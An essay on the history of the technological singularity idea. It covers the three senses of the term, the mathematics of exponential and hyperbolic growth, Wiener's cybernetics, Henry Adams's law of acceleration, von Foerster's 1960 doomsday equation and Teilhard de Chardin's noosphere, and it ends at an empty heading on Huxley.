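# How the Idea of a Technological Singularity Developed, from Cybernetics to Transhumanism

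## What the singularity means and how its history can be traced

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which technological change becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee or direct. Most versions specify a cause, usually machines more intelligent than their makers, and several specify a date. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and novelist, put the term into print in 1983, though a friend of the mathematician John von Neumann had reported in 1958 that von Neumann used the word "singularity" in conversation. Related ideas are older. Since at least 1904, writers had plotted historical change as an accelerating curve, and others had described humanity as a single organism or as the beginnings of a planetary mind. In the 1940s, a group of mathematicians, engineers and physiologists founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.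 Transhumanists, who believe that people may and should use technology to exceed their biological limits, later drew on some of these earlier ideas, while the others resembled transhumanist thinking without influencing it.

Short definitions of the singularity tend to be loose. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) describes an event or phase that will radically change human civilization. In a 2005 passage reproduced in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil describes a future period of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Except that it is in the past, the Industrial Revolution would arguably fit Kurzweil's description. Understanding a particular writer's claim therefore requires asking what they expect to happen and why.

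### Three claims under one name

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of the term in the literature and grouped most of them into three categories: accelerating change, a prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, had made much the same division in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He gave each category a modest core claim and a stronger one.

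Accelerating change is the view that technological advances speed up further advances, so each century brings more change than the last. Its strong form, which Yudkowsky associates with Kurzweil, holds that this change follows curves smooth enough for forecasters to predict when future advances will arrive.

Vinge used "singularity" to mean a prediction horizon, by analogy with the event horizon of a black hole, past which an outside observer sees nothing. The argument is that once minds greater than ours exist, the future will be stranger than anything we can picture. In its strong form, the argument holds that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because anyone who could predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves would have to play as well as Deep Blue. But the chess example doesn't show that the future is absolutely unpredictable, since a weak player who cannot predict Deep Blue's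 next move can still predict with some confidence that it will win.

The British statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. A machine better than people at designing machines would, he argued, design a better one, and so on. Yudkowsky compares this process to a nuclear chain reaction, which keeps growing only if each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 1.1, a single improvement leads to about 117 improvements in the fiftieth round, whereas if it is 0.9, the series stops after about ten improvements in total.

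The core claims are broadly compatible, but the strong versions contradict one another. For example, a forecaster might extend today's curve of computing power to 2099, well past the arrival of machines smarter than people. That forecast contradicts the strong horizon claim, under which nobody can predict that period at all. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim, under which progress would leave the old curve as soon as machines took over the research. None of the three claims requires the others. Engineers could sustain exponential growth for a long time without building a machine that improves itself. In a simple model that Sandberg describes, machine intelligence rises at a constant rate but still surprises everyone when it crosses the narrow range of human ability.

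The three also require different evidence. Historical data on the pace of invention bear on accelerating change, but Sandberg doubts that such data could support or refute a prediction horizon or an intelligence explosion. Past trends provide little evidence about a mechanism that has not yet started.

Speakers still mix these meanings. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Elon Musk said in February 2025 that humanity was "on the event horizon of the singularity", and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that June that we were past it and that "the takeoff has started". Both use the horizon to mean a point of no return rather than a limit on foresight, and Altman's "takeoff" belongs to the idea of an intelligence explosion.

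### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

In the strict mathematical sense, a "singularity" is a point at which a quantity has no finite value. Whether a growth curve has one depends on how the rate of growth varies with size.

Let x be the quantity that grows, x0 its starting value and k a constant. Under exponential growth the rate of increase is proportional to x:

dx/dt = kx, which gives x = x0·e^(kt).

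The percentage rate stays the same for ever, and x is finite at every date, however distant. Under hyperbolic growth the rate of increase is proportional to the square of x:

dx/dt = kx², which gives x = x0/(1 − k·x0·t).

Here the percentage rate is itself kx, so it rises as x rises. The denominator falls to zero at t = 1/(k·x0), and at that date the formula has no finite value. With x0 = 1 and k = 0.01, both quantities start out growing at 1% a year:

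| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 90 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 100 | 2.72 | no finite value |

For half a century, an observer with imperfect data would struggle to tell the exponential quantity from the hyperbolic one. They end differently because of their doubling times. The exponential quantity doubles every 69 years. The hyperbolic one doubles in 50 years, then in 25, then in 12.5, and so on, and these intervals add up to exactly 100 years.

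Any power of x above 1, not just the square, makes x infinite in finite time. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sets this out for a model of automated AI research. If dx/dt = kx^(1+ε), with ε greater than zero, x becomes infinite at t = 1/(ε·k·x0^ε). With the same x0 and k, reducing ε from 1 to 0.1 moves the date from year 100 to year 1,000.

Growth can also be faster than any exponential yet remain finite at every date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example dx/dt = x·log(x), which produces a doubly exponential curve. He also points out that real improvement comes in rounds, because each machine has to design, build and test the next. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period and no singularity occurs, however large the gain in each. The computer scientist Ray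 Solomonoff sketched the opposite case in 1985. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, and the faster machines then do the research for the next doubling in one year, the one after in six months, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into four years, though nobody knows how to manufacture chips on that schedule.

Sandberg found few, if any, people who believe in a literal infinity, with the physicist Frank Tipler as a possible exception. Kurzweil, the writer the public most associates with the singularity, thought a mathematical one unlikely because he could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge. Chalmers (2016), in *The Singularity*, accepts that a rapid rise to the limits of physics might not meet the strict definition but finds the name close enough. Sandberg complains that the word has led critics to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. He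 treats an infinity in a growth model as physicists treat one in a theory of gravity, as a sign that the theory no longer applies. That seems right, but it limits what the model can forecast. A date calculated from a hyperbola is only the latest date by which the formula must have failed, and the formula cannot be used to predict what happens instead.

### Cybernetics

Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* appeared in 1948 and gave the new field its name, from the Greek for "steersman". Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had chosen the word the summer before. Plato had already used a form of it for piloting, and the French physicist Ampère for the science of government, but Wiener did not know this at the time, according to Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics*.

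The central idea is feedback, the return of a system's output to its input. A household thermostat is the standard example. It measures the air temperature, turns the heating on if the room is colder than the setting, and turns it off when the room reaches the setting. The heating changes the temperature that controls it, so the device seems to pursue a goal. *Heron's regulator, Drebbel's thermostat, and Watt's governor*, an account of early self-regulating devices, even credits a thermostat with a purpose "in a philosophical sense".

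Wiener came to feedback through war work. He and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to predict the paths of aircraft for anti-aircraft guns, and they had to allow for the behavior of the gunner and the pilot. They concluded that voluntary movement also works by feedback. When a person reaches for a pencil, the nervous system keeps registering how far the hand still has to go, and the movement shrinks the gap without the person commanding each muscle in turn. Engineers knew that a steering mechanism that corrects too sharply will overshoot, correct back, overshoot further and finally break down in wild oscillation. Wiener and Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any patients behaved like this. He immediately said yes, because people with injuries to the cerebellum often suffer from "purpose tremor", in which the hand swings past its target and back. This was among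 the best early evidence the cyberneticians had that one theory might cover both machines and the nervous system.

In all these examples, feedback reduces an error. Feedback can also amplify, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound grows into a howl. Good's intelligence explosion is amplifying feedback.

Cybernetics also adopted a new way to measure information. Wiener's unit, now called a bit, is the amount of information conveyed by a single choice between two equally likely alternatives. Picking one of eight equally likely messages takes three such choices, so it conveys three bits, whether the message travels by telegraph wire or by nerve. Wiener wrote that he, the statistician R. A. Fisher and the engineer Claude Shannon had all reached the idea at about the same time.

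Ten conferences carried these ideas beyond engineering. The Josiah Macy Foundation sponsored them between March 1946 and April 1953, and the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch chaired them. The American Society for Cybernetics' *Summary* lists 21 core members at the opening meeting. They included Wiener, von Neumann, Rosenblueth, Bigelow, the logician Walter Pitts, the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson, and many psychologists and psychiatrists. Shannon came three times as a guest, and the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby came once, in 1952. Heinz von Foerster, who later fitted a hyperbola to the growth of world population, joined in 1949. He edited the proceedings and persuaded the group to put Wiener's word "cybernetics" in its title.

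The importance of these meetings is easy to overstate. The American Society for Cybernetics calls it misleading to say that cybernetics arose from them, and Wiener, Rosenblueth and Bigelow had already published their paper on purpose and feedback in 1943. Neither Wiener nor von Neumann attended from the eighth conference onward. No proceedings exist for the first five conferences, so accounts of what people said there rest mostly on notes and later memories. Some members also thought the publicity had become excessive. By 1950 magazines were presenting the group as leaders of a coming fusion of man and machine, and at the seventh conference the physiologist Ralph Gerard complained of inflated claims.

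### Transhumanism and technological posthumanism

That fusion is a transhumanist theme, but not everyone who looks forward to superhuman machines is a transhumanist. Krüger (2021) separates two groups in *“The Singularity is near!” Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism*. Transhumanists, whose movement he traces mainly to California in the 1960s, want to improve human beings and focus on longer life, sharper minds and freezing the dead for later revival. Technological posthumanists expect artificial minds to succeed humanity and carry evolution forward. Krüger names four: the roboticist Hans Moravec, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, Tipler and Kurzweil. They see human immortality, achieved by copying minds from brains into computers (uploading), as a welcome by-product.

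Krüger also claims that the four argued from cybernetic theory and did not refer to the transhumanist movement before the early 2000s. If he is right, their ideas and transhumanism developed separately for decades. The distinction is clearer for Moravec than for Kurzweil. Krüger notes that Kurzweil has written self-help books on living longer since the 1990s, and this is a transhumanist concern by Krüger's own description.

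### Grades of evidence

Many ideas in this history look alike, so it is easy to claim that one thinker influenced another. The evidence for such claims falls into four grades.

Explicit acknowledgment is the strongest evidence that one writer influenced another. The later writer names the earlier one and says what he took from him. Wiener, for example, wrote that he had been Bertrand Russell's student and owed much to him.

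Documented contact means that records show two people met or corresponded, or that one reviewed the other's work. Von Neumann (1949) reviewed Wiener's book, and the two men had attended the same conferences. This shows that von Neumann knew the ideas, but not that he accepted them. In 1949 he sent the Macy group a message arguing that its favourite model of the neuron could not account for human abilities.

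Probable reading means that a book circulated among a writer's colleagues and fits the writer's argument or vocabulary, but no citation survives. This inference can be wrong. Wiener's theory of prediction overlaps with a paper that the Russian mathematician Kolmogorov published in 1941, but Wiener reports that he had done much of his own work before anyone drew his attention to the Russians. A historian who had only the dates might infer that Wiener worked from Kolmogorov's paper.

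Resemblance alone is the weakest grade of evidence that one thinker influenced another, even when the resemblance is close. For example, Ord worked out the x·log(x) growth law and a justification for it before discovering that Kurzweil had published both more than twenty years earlier. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) report strong resonances between the ideas of the singularity's believers and those of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit who foresaw a final convergence of all minds, but they treat a direct historical link as no more than possible.

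Dates at least rule some influences out. The traditions overlap in time, and these are their main texts in order:

- 1904 and 1909: Henry Adams, essays on a law of acceleration in history
- 1943: Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology"
- 1948: Wiener, *Cybernetics*
- 1950: Alan Turing, "Computing Machinery and Intelligence"
- 1955: Teilhard de Chardin, *The Phenomenon of Man*, published after his death
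- 1956: Ashby, *An Introduction to Cybernetics*
- 1957: Julian Huxley, "Transhumanism"
- 1958: Stanislaw Ulam, tribute to von Neumann
- 1960: von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, "Doomsday"
- 1965: Good, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine"
- 1977: Valentin Turchin, *The Phenomenon of Science*
- 1983: Vinge, one-page article in the magazine *Omni*
- 1988: Moravec, *Mind Children*
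- 1993: Vinge, "The Coming Technological Singularity"
- 1994: Tipler, *The Physics of Immortality*
- 1999: Kurzweil, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*
- 2005: Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Near*

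## Growth curves drawn through history: Henry Adams and Heinz von Foerster

Anyone who claims that history is speeding up needs a rising quantity and a record of it over time. Henry Adams, an American historian, used the power people got from coal. Heinz von Foerster, the cybernetician who edited the Macy conference proceedings, used world population. Both men extended their curves to a point at which the past would no longer be a guide to the future, and the dates they gave have passed.

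### Coal as a measure of progress

In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, Adams proposed that a historian could measure progress as an engineer measures power. He chose coal output as his gauge because nineteenth-century society already judged itself by it. He wrote that the world's coal output had roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900.

Adams counted useful power rather than tons of coal, because a ton yielded three or four times as much power in 1900 as in 1840. This choice made his curve noticeably steeper. Six doublings multiply power by 64. If engines had become three or four times as efficient, the tonnage rose only 16 to 21 times, doubling about every 14 or 15 years.

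Adams checked the ten-year doubling rate against steamships. A passenger in 1905 could cross the ocean on a ship of 30,000 horsepower, and halving that figure every ten years gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which he considered accurate enough for his purposes. He named no ship from 1835, so the example illustrates the rate more than it tests it.

Adams admitted that he had no figures from before about 1820. For the eighteenth century, he wrote, "theory may assume what it likes", perhaps a doubling every 25 or 50 years. To save trouble, he carried one uniform rate back from 1800 to 1400. He also suggested that the pull of one century might be the square of the previous century's, but added that any other formula would do as well. These guesses matter more than he acknowledged. Doubling every ten years is ordinary exponential growth, at 7% a year. The rate itself rises only if earlier doublings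 took longer, and Adams had assumed how long those took.

At the same rate, power would multiply about a thousandfold in a century. Adams expected every American who lived into the year 2000 to know how to control unlimited power, and to think in complexities that no earlier mind could imagine. One more generation of such growth, he thought, would require "a new social mind". He considered that growth might level off, as a plant's does, but he had little patience with the economist John Stuart Mill, who had expected a long stationary period to follow the explosion of new power. The discovery of radium had persuaded Adams that the supply of force was inexhaustible.

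### The rule of phase

Five years later he tried to date the change. Adams signed "The Rule of Phase Applied to History" on 1 January 1909, and his brother Brooks published it after Henry's death in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (Adams, 1919). The title refers to the work of the American physicist Willard Gibbs on the conditions under which a substance is solid, liquid or gas. Water heated at a steady pressure stays liquid until it reaches a critical point, then becomes steam. Adams treated human thought as a substance that behaves this way. He replaced pressure with attraction, meaning the pull of nature's forces on the mind, replaced temperature with acceleration, and kept volume.

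Adams then needed one change of phase that nobody would dispute. He chose the scientific revolution, which he placed between 1500 and 1700 and dated to 1600 in his calculations. It ended a Religious Phase that stretched back beyond any record and began a Mechanical Phase, the age of Galileo, Newton and the steam engine.

Finding a law of motion took him two attempts. He began with gravity and the comet of 1843, which fell towards the sun, swung round it within hours and flew back out. The comet turned out to be too slow. By Adams's reckoning society commanded a thousand times more power in 1900 than in 1800, and no falling body speeds up like that. So he turned to electricity and adopted what he called its usual law of squares, under which the average motion of each phase is the square of the motion in the phase before. If motion goes up by squares, he reasoned, duration must come down by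 square roots. With the Mechanical Phase set at 300 years, the rest is arithmetic:

| Phase | Length | End |
|---|---|---|
| Religious | 300², or 90,000 years | 1600 |
| Mechanical | 300 years | 1900 |
| Electric | √300, or about 17½ years | 1917 |
| Ethereal | √17½, or about 4 years | 1921 |

The last phase is named after the ether, the medium that physicists then believed carried light. Thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities" when the phase ended in 1921.

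Adams also allowed that a physicist might want to extend the Mechanical Phase by another hundred years, in which case the Ethereal Phase would last until about 2025. He doesn't show the calculation, but a Mechanical Phase from 1600 to 2000 would last 400 years, the next phase 20 and the one after that about four and a half. Fisher and Severini credit Adams with predicting that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by or before 2025. In the essay, however, that phrase describes the twentieth century as a whole, and 2025 is his alternative date for the end of the Ethereal Phase.

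Adams mentioned a third possible boundary but did not follow it up. He wrote that the Mechanical Phase might already have ended around 1870, when the dynamo came into use. The phase would then have lasted 270 years, the next one about 16 and the last one four, and thought would have reached its limit in about 1890, almost twenty years before he was writing.

The square roots are a bigger problem than the choice of boundary, because their results depend on the unit of time, and no real law of history could depend on that. The square root of the 300-year Mechanical Phase is about 17 years when the calculation is done in years. In months, the phase lasts 3,600, the square root is 60 months, and the whole series ends in 1905. In decades, the series ends in 1978.

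Repeated square roots also do not produce an end point. After the phase of four years would come phases of about two years, 1.4 years and 1.2 years, getting closer to one year but never shorter than that. Their total length therefore grows without limit, whereas a hyperbola's doubling times add up to a finite period. Adams ended his series in 1921 because he treated the ether as the last phase that thought could pass through, but nothing in his formula requires it to end there.

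Adams also did not settle what would happen at the end. The current of thought might stop flowing, which would bring about the stationary period he had made fun of in 1904. Or people might gain control of cosmic forces, with consequences as surprising as a worm's change into a butterfly. He called the exercise a guess made for amusement and left the real formula to the physicists. His brother Brooks admitted that Henry loved paradox but insisted that he was intensely serious about his philosophy. The literary scholar Max James (1987) attributes the gloomy predictions to a religious cast of mind that searched for the absolute, not to the science that Adams credited. The dates, at least, support James's reading, since Adams used almost no data to calculate them.

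### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster based his growth curve on data. In November 1960, he and two of his students at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in the journal *Science*. They started from the growth rate per head, which is the birth rate minus the death rate. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food and space, so this rate falls as the bottle fills. Their population then levels off in an S-shaped curve.

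Human beings, the three argued, may work the other way round because they can talk to one another. Animals that cannot communicate are stuck competing among themselves. People form coalitions, and in the extreme case the whole species acts like one player in a two-player game against nature. A bigger coalition plays better, so the growth rate per head should rise with the population N:

dN/dt = a·N^(1 + 1/k), which gives N = K/(T − t)^k.

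Here t is the year, T is the date when the formula becomes infinite, and a, k and K are constants. If k equals 1, the curve is an exact hyperbola.

To fix the constants they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and threw out any that seemed to have been copied from another. The best fit was

N = 1.79×10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The estimates typically differ from this curve by about 7%, which is a close match for very rough figures spanning two thousand years. Under the formula, each doubling takes about half the time remaining before 2026.87.

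The decimal .87 falls in the middle of November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The three gave the date a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so they could not have derived a particular year from the data, let alone a particular day.

They also ran the curve backwards, for fun. It gives 200,000 people a million years ago and puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, although the highest estimates of the universe's age at the time were about 24 billion years. They accepted that the formula broke down in the remote past, where the assumption of communication loses its meaning, but they were less ready to look for a similar limit in the future.

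Most people who worried about population in 1960 feared famine. Von Foerster and his students thought technology had kept pace with population growth for a hundred generations and would do so for three more, so they expected our descendants to be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. They proposed a cybernetic remedy, a "peoplo-stat" that would work like a thermostat, holding the population at a chosen level by roughly halving the birth rate, to just over two children per family.

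### A joke that its author defended

The press enjoyed the story. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* introduced von Foerster as "the latest to cry extinction of the human race", and the *Pogo* comic strip built a series around him. But mathematicians and demographers wrote in to call the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to the historian Alan MacEachern, whose account appears in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). In *Doomsday* (Robertson, Bond and colleagues, 1961), *Science* printed letters from six correspondents and a reply that made no concessions on the mathematics.

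It is hard to say how seriously von Foerster meant his doomsday prediction. He had trained as a magician in Austria, and he never wrote about population again. MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through his papers and found that he alone had written the replies to critics, although they carried all three names. He had also drafted a withering answer to one letter before learning, at the last moment, that its writer was joking. A woman in Nova Scotia who had read about doomsday in *Time* wrote to him that women like her had no real choice about how many children to bear. He replied that he agreed wholeheartedly, and MacEachern finds nothing in his writings to suggest that he wanted governments to force down the birth rate.

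Others took the equation at face value. According to SciTechDaily, textbooks of genetics, ecology and demography cited it regularly from the 1960s to the 1980s, and a chemical industry witness presented it to a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963.

### How the fit broke

They had some excuse, because the formula predicted population well for thirty years. The table below compares its predictions with the actual population. The years when the population reached two, four, five and eight billion come from Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), and the other totals are rounded.

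| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | about 3 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | just over 6 |
| 2020 | 27 | just under 8 |
| 2022 | 37 | 8 |

Sources differ slightly on when world population fell behind von Foerster's forecast. MacEachern dates this to about 1993, while Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds population still ahead of the forecast in 1994. The actual and forecast curves cross around that time, so a small difference in the population estimate or the fit can move the date by a year or two.

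The growth rate had peaked much earlier. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* puts the peak at about 2.3% a year in 1963, when the formula called for only 1.5%. Population was therefore growing faster than the formula required, and by 1974 it was about half a billion above the forecast. The actual rate then kept falling while the required rate rose to nearly 3% in 1993 and more than 14% in 2020, and the surplus disappeared. Someone checking the forecast in 1985 would have found that the population totals still fit it well but the growth rates, which come from the same census figures, did not.

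The formula gave impossible results well before its final date. From about May 2025, it implied that the world's population would double in less than nine months, the length of a pregnancy.

Demographers now explain the failure by looking at births and deaths separately. Dean Spears, an economic demographer at the University of Texas, told Popular Science that population had soared because sanitation, better nutrition and the germ theory of disease helped more children survive. People were not having many more babies. That kind of growth is limited, because a death rate can't fall below zero and families tend to have fewer children once most of them survive. Contraception, schooling for women and the move to cities reduced births further. Von Foerster's equation combined births and deaths into a single growth rate, so it didn't show that the death rate was approaching its lower limit.

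Spears adds that specialists of the time knew this and never had reason to expect such growth to continue. They were right about the cause. But conventional projections were repeatedly too low in the 1960s and 1970s, and the hyperbola was more accurate, as the economist Javier Birchenall points out in a 2026 *Science* piece quoted in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026).

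On the predicted day, researchers held a "Doomsday Conference" in a Vienna palace. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026) reports that they debated whether a warning can prevent the thing it warns of, as warnings about the ozone layer arguably did. Von Foerster's paper probably doesn't deserve that credit, because the population growth rate peaked within three years of publication, too soon for the paper to have changed many families' plans. Spears believes that birth rates would have fallen even without the coercive policies that China and India later adopted.

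### Good description, poor forecast

Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist who has written on how many people the Earth can support, told Popular Science that von Foerster was right about the past but wrong about the future. This is how the hyperbola is usually defended today, and the defence is fair for the 24 estimates. But how well the curve fits the past depends on where it begins and ends. Birchenall imagines an observer in 200 BCE who extends the trend of the preceding Neolithic age, when people took up farming. That observer would have expected the world to reach its present population by the year 1000.

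Von Foerster and his students wrote that Charlemagne, using the evidence of his own day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, and that by 1960 the error was down to ten years. Most of this apparent improvement comes from the date getting closer. As a share of the time left until doomsday, the errors are about 24%, 26%, 14% and 15%.

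They also described their forecast as a modest step, only 4% beyond the last observation. The step is small compared with the time since the birth of Christ, but during those 67 years their curve rises from under three billion people to infinity. A small error in the assumed growth law would distort the forecast most in this period.

Adams could explain what drove the curve only by analogy with electricity. Von Foerster's coalitions are at least a possible mechanism, but a good fit to the population totals cannot confirm it, because any process that raised the growth rate in step with population would produce the same curve. In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019), the essayist Scott Alexander discusses a related mechanism, in which more people produce more technology and more technology supports more people. On this account, that feedback produced the hyperbolic growth,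 which stopped in the 1960s because prosperity no longer led to more people and hence more inventors.

Alexander then suggests that AI could restart the loop by letting money buy researchers directly, without anyone having to raise them first. He calls the essay "very speculative" in the SSC Podcast version (2019) and credits the AI researcher Paul Christiano with most of its good ideas. Under his proposal, the population record would be a less useful guide to the future, because growth would no longer depend on the number of people. Testing the proposal would require measuring how much research machines do and how much that speeds up further research, figures that neither Adams nor von Foerster had.

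## Evolution read as convergence: Teilhard de Chardin, Vernadsky and Julian Huxley

Unlike Adams and von Foerster, who each plotted a quantity, Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, argued from the whole history of life. He believed that living things had been growing more complex and more conscious from the start, that in human beings evolution had begun to converge rather than branch, and that this would end in a union of all minds. The Russian geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky and the English biologist Julian Huxley, who made "transhumanism" the name of a creed, held partly similar views, but neither shared Teilhard's idea of how the process would end.

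### How the noosphere got its name

The noosphere is the layer of human thought and communication around the Earth. Teilhard de Chardin formed the word from the Greek for "mind", to match "biosphere", the layer of living things. He coined it by 1923 at the latest, two years before the date Huxley gave. Teilhard's essay *Hominization*, dated 6 May 1923, has a section titled "the human sphere or the noosphere", according to the contents list of his collected *Écrits scientifiques* (2006).

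That essay appeared in book form only in 1957. The philosopher Édouard Le Roy, a friend of Teilhard's, introduced the word "noosphere" to the public in lectures at the Collège de France in 1927. Vernadsky had lectured in Paris a few years earlier, and he later wrote that Le Roy had started from his account of the biosphere and worked out the noosphere together with Teilhard. Vernadsky later adopted the word, which his own lectures had helped to prompt. Le Roy was a follower of the philosopher Henri Bergson, whose *Creative Evolution* also profoundly influenced Teilhard when he was a theology student in England, according to EBSCO's *Teilhard de Chardin Attempts to Reconcile Religion and Evolution*.

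Vernadsky and Teilhard meant different things by "noosphere". Vernadsky studied how living matter moves carbon, nitrogen and phosphorus around the planet. He argued that since the industrial revolution, human thought and technology had become a force on the same scale, so the Earth was entering a new geological stage. Turner (2021), in *Differentiating the Concepts of Technosphere, Noosphere, and Global Brain*, calls this version purely physical and adds that Vernadsky described a potential change more than a finished one, in which humanity, acting as a single entity, would rebuild the biosphere in its own interests. Scientists can test the claim about scale, for instance by comparing the world's use of nitrogen fertilizer with the nitrogen that living things take from the air. That humanity would act as a single entity was a hope, and Vernadsky, who died in 1945, did not foresee how badly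 the same power might damage the planet.

Teilhard understood convergence as a gathering of minds. In the 1920s he described the noosphere as a sphere of reflection, conscious invention and the felt union of souls. Huxley, in his introduction to Teilhard's *The Phenomenon of Man* (1955), complained that Teilhard never made clear whether the noosphere was the people who think or the body of organized thought in which they live, as fish live in water. Anyone forecasting convergence needs to settle this, because the body of thought can grow without bringing people any closer together.

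### From molecules to a super-brain

Teilhard de Chardin finished the manuscript of *The Phenomenon of Man* in 1938, but his Jesuit superiors never allowed him to publish it. Only living authors needed permission, so he left his papers to a friend, and the book came out in France in 1955, the year he died. *The Formation of the Noosphere*, a shorter work he published in a Belgian journal in January 1947, had already covered nearly every step of the book's argument.

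Teilhard observed that thousands of atoms make up a large carbon molecule, thousands of molecules make up a cell, and an animal has so many cells that each is a negligible part of the whole. He held that consciousness rises with this kind of organization, which is his law of complexity and consciousness. He thought that even simple matter must have a faint trace of mind, because mind could not otherwise have grown gradually out of it. In the book he reduced the law to two equations: evolution is a rise of consciousness, and a rise of consciousness is the effect of union.

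Teilhard argued that until human beings appeared, life had evolved into ever more divergent branches. In each branch, limbs and teeth became tools, such as hooves, wings or tusks, and this specialization led to a dead end. Humans escaped this because their tools were separate from their bodies and because they could reflect. An animal knows, he wrote, but only a human being knows that he knows. He argued that reflection allowed people to communicate and unite, so human groups that might have become separate species mixed instead.

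In Teilhard's account, the pressure to converge comes from the roundness of the Earth, because people and ideas that could spread out for ever on an endless plain run into one another on a sphere. He observed that population was growing almost geometrically while each person's movement, information and influence were coming to extend over the whole planet. He compared the noosphere to a heavenly body that heats up as it contracts.

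He then looked for its organs, and saw schools, libraries and museums as a system of heredity, because they hand down knowledge as genes hand down bodily traits. He saw machines as one great mechanism around the Earth, because they depend on one another for their invention and use. He thought radio and television already linked everyone in a kind of shared consciousness. Electronic computers, signalling hundreds of thousands of times a second, relieved the brain of tedious work, and he believed they were preparing a revolution in research by speeding up thought. All these devices together, he wrote, were the outward form of "a particular kind of super-Brain".

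This came only eleven months after ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, was shown to the public in the United States. But the computers in Teilhard's account serve a brain whose thinking units are people, and the machines do not reason for themselves or design their successors.

Teilhard even found unemployment reassuring. Machines had put tens of millions of people out of work, and he considered it "a biological absurdity" to force them back into the industrial system, because he thought life had always advanced by shifting routine tasks to mechanisms and freeing the mind. He expected the spare energy to go into research, which hundreds of thousands of people already pursued in teams.

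Teilhard thought research could in turn change the researchers. With hormones and genes coming under human control, he wrote in *The Phenomenon of Man*, "thought might artificially perfect the thinking instrument itself". He called this the rebound of evolution. It matches the first step of Good's intelligence explosion, but with human brains in place of machines. Teilhard did not go on to ask whether better brains would make the next improvement come faster, as an intelligence explosion requires.

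### The Omega Point

Teilhard thought that unanimity could not keep growing for ever, because "every cone has an apex". He called the apex the Omega Point. All minds would meet there around a single centre, which he identified with God. Tipler later reused the name for a theory in physics.

Teilhard argued that union makes parts more distinct, as when the cells of a body specialize, so nobody would dissolve into Omega like a grain of salt in water. Each person would remain conscious of himself or herself and become more fully a person through love of the others. He therefore did not consider forced unity to be true union. In his view, Communism and National Socialism had produced "the ant-hill instead of brotherhood", though he also regarded totalitarianism as the distortion of something magnificent.

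In the 1947 essay Teilhard then asked what would happen at the apex. Humanity would be alone, with no other thinking planets to join, so the law of complexity and consciousness would have nothing left to act on. Under the laws of physics, the noosphere would then decay. But people cannot keep working, he argued, if they believe that everything they achieve will perish, and this need for permanence would be strongest in a united humanity. He concluded that consciousness would break out of space and time and reach a centre where everything irreplaceable survives.

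Teilhard de Chardin expected none of this soon, and thought humanity might need "several million years" to reach its point of balance. In the sequel, *The Human Rebound of Evolution and its Consequences*, he declined to forecast how long the process would last or what stages it would pass through. In *The Phyletic Structure of the Human Group* (1951), he drew the human family as a diagram with two critical points. The lower one marks the birth of individual reflection. In the key, he labelled the upper one, collective reflection, "conjectural".

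### The singularities of the human species

Teilhard also used the word "singularity", in the title of his 1954 essay "The Singularities of the Human Species", which has three parts, on an original, a present and a terminal singularity. In French, as in older English, a singularity is a peculiarity, something that sets a thing apart. The publisher's description of *The Appearance of Man*, the collection that contains the essay, gives the essay's subject as "the peculiarities of the human species". According to the same description, Teilhard wrote it after reading a book by the agnostic biologist Jean Rostand, and he wanted to show that science, after taking away one human privilege after another since Galileo, was now putting humanity back at the head of nature.

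The three parts match the outline of his earlier work, with reflection at the beginning, convergence now and a critical point at the end. Campa (2018), in *Il culto della singolarità*, places Teilhard's use of "singularity" among the biological ones, in which the word means a major leap in evolution, such as the origin of life or of human beings. He distinguishes this from the technological sense, which he traces to von Neumann. The distinction seems right, because nothing in Teilhard's scheme becomes infinite at a particular date, and he believed he could describe his terminal singularity in some detail, down to the survival of each personality. A writer who saw the future as hidden behind a horizon could not have described it so fully.

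### Huxley's secular version

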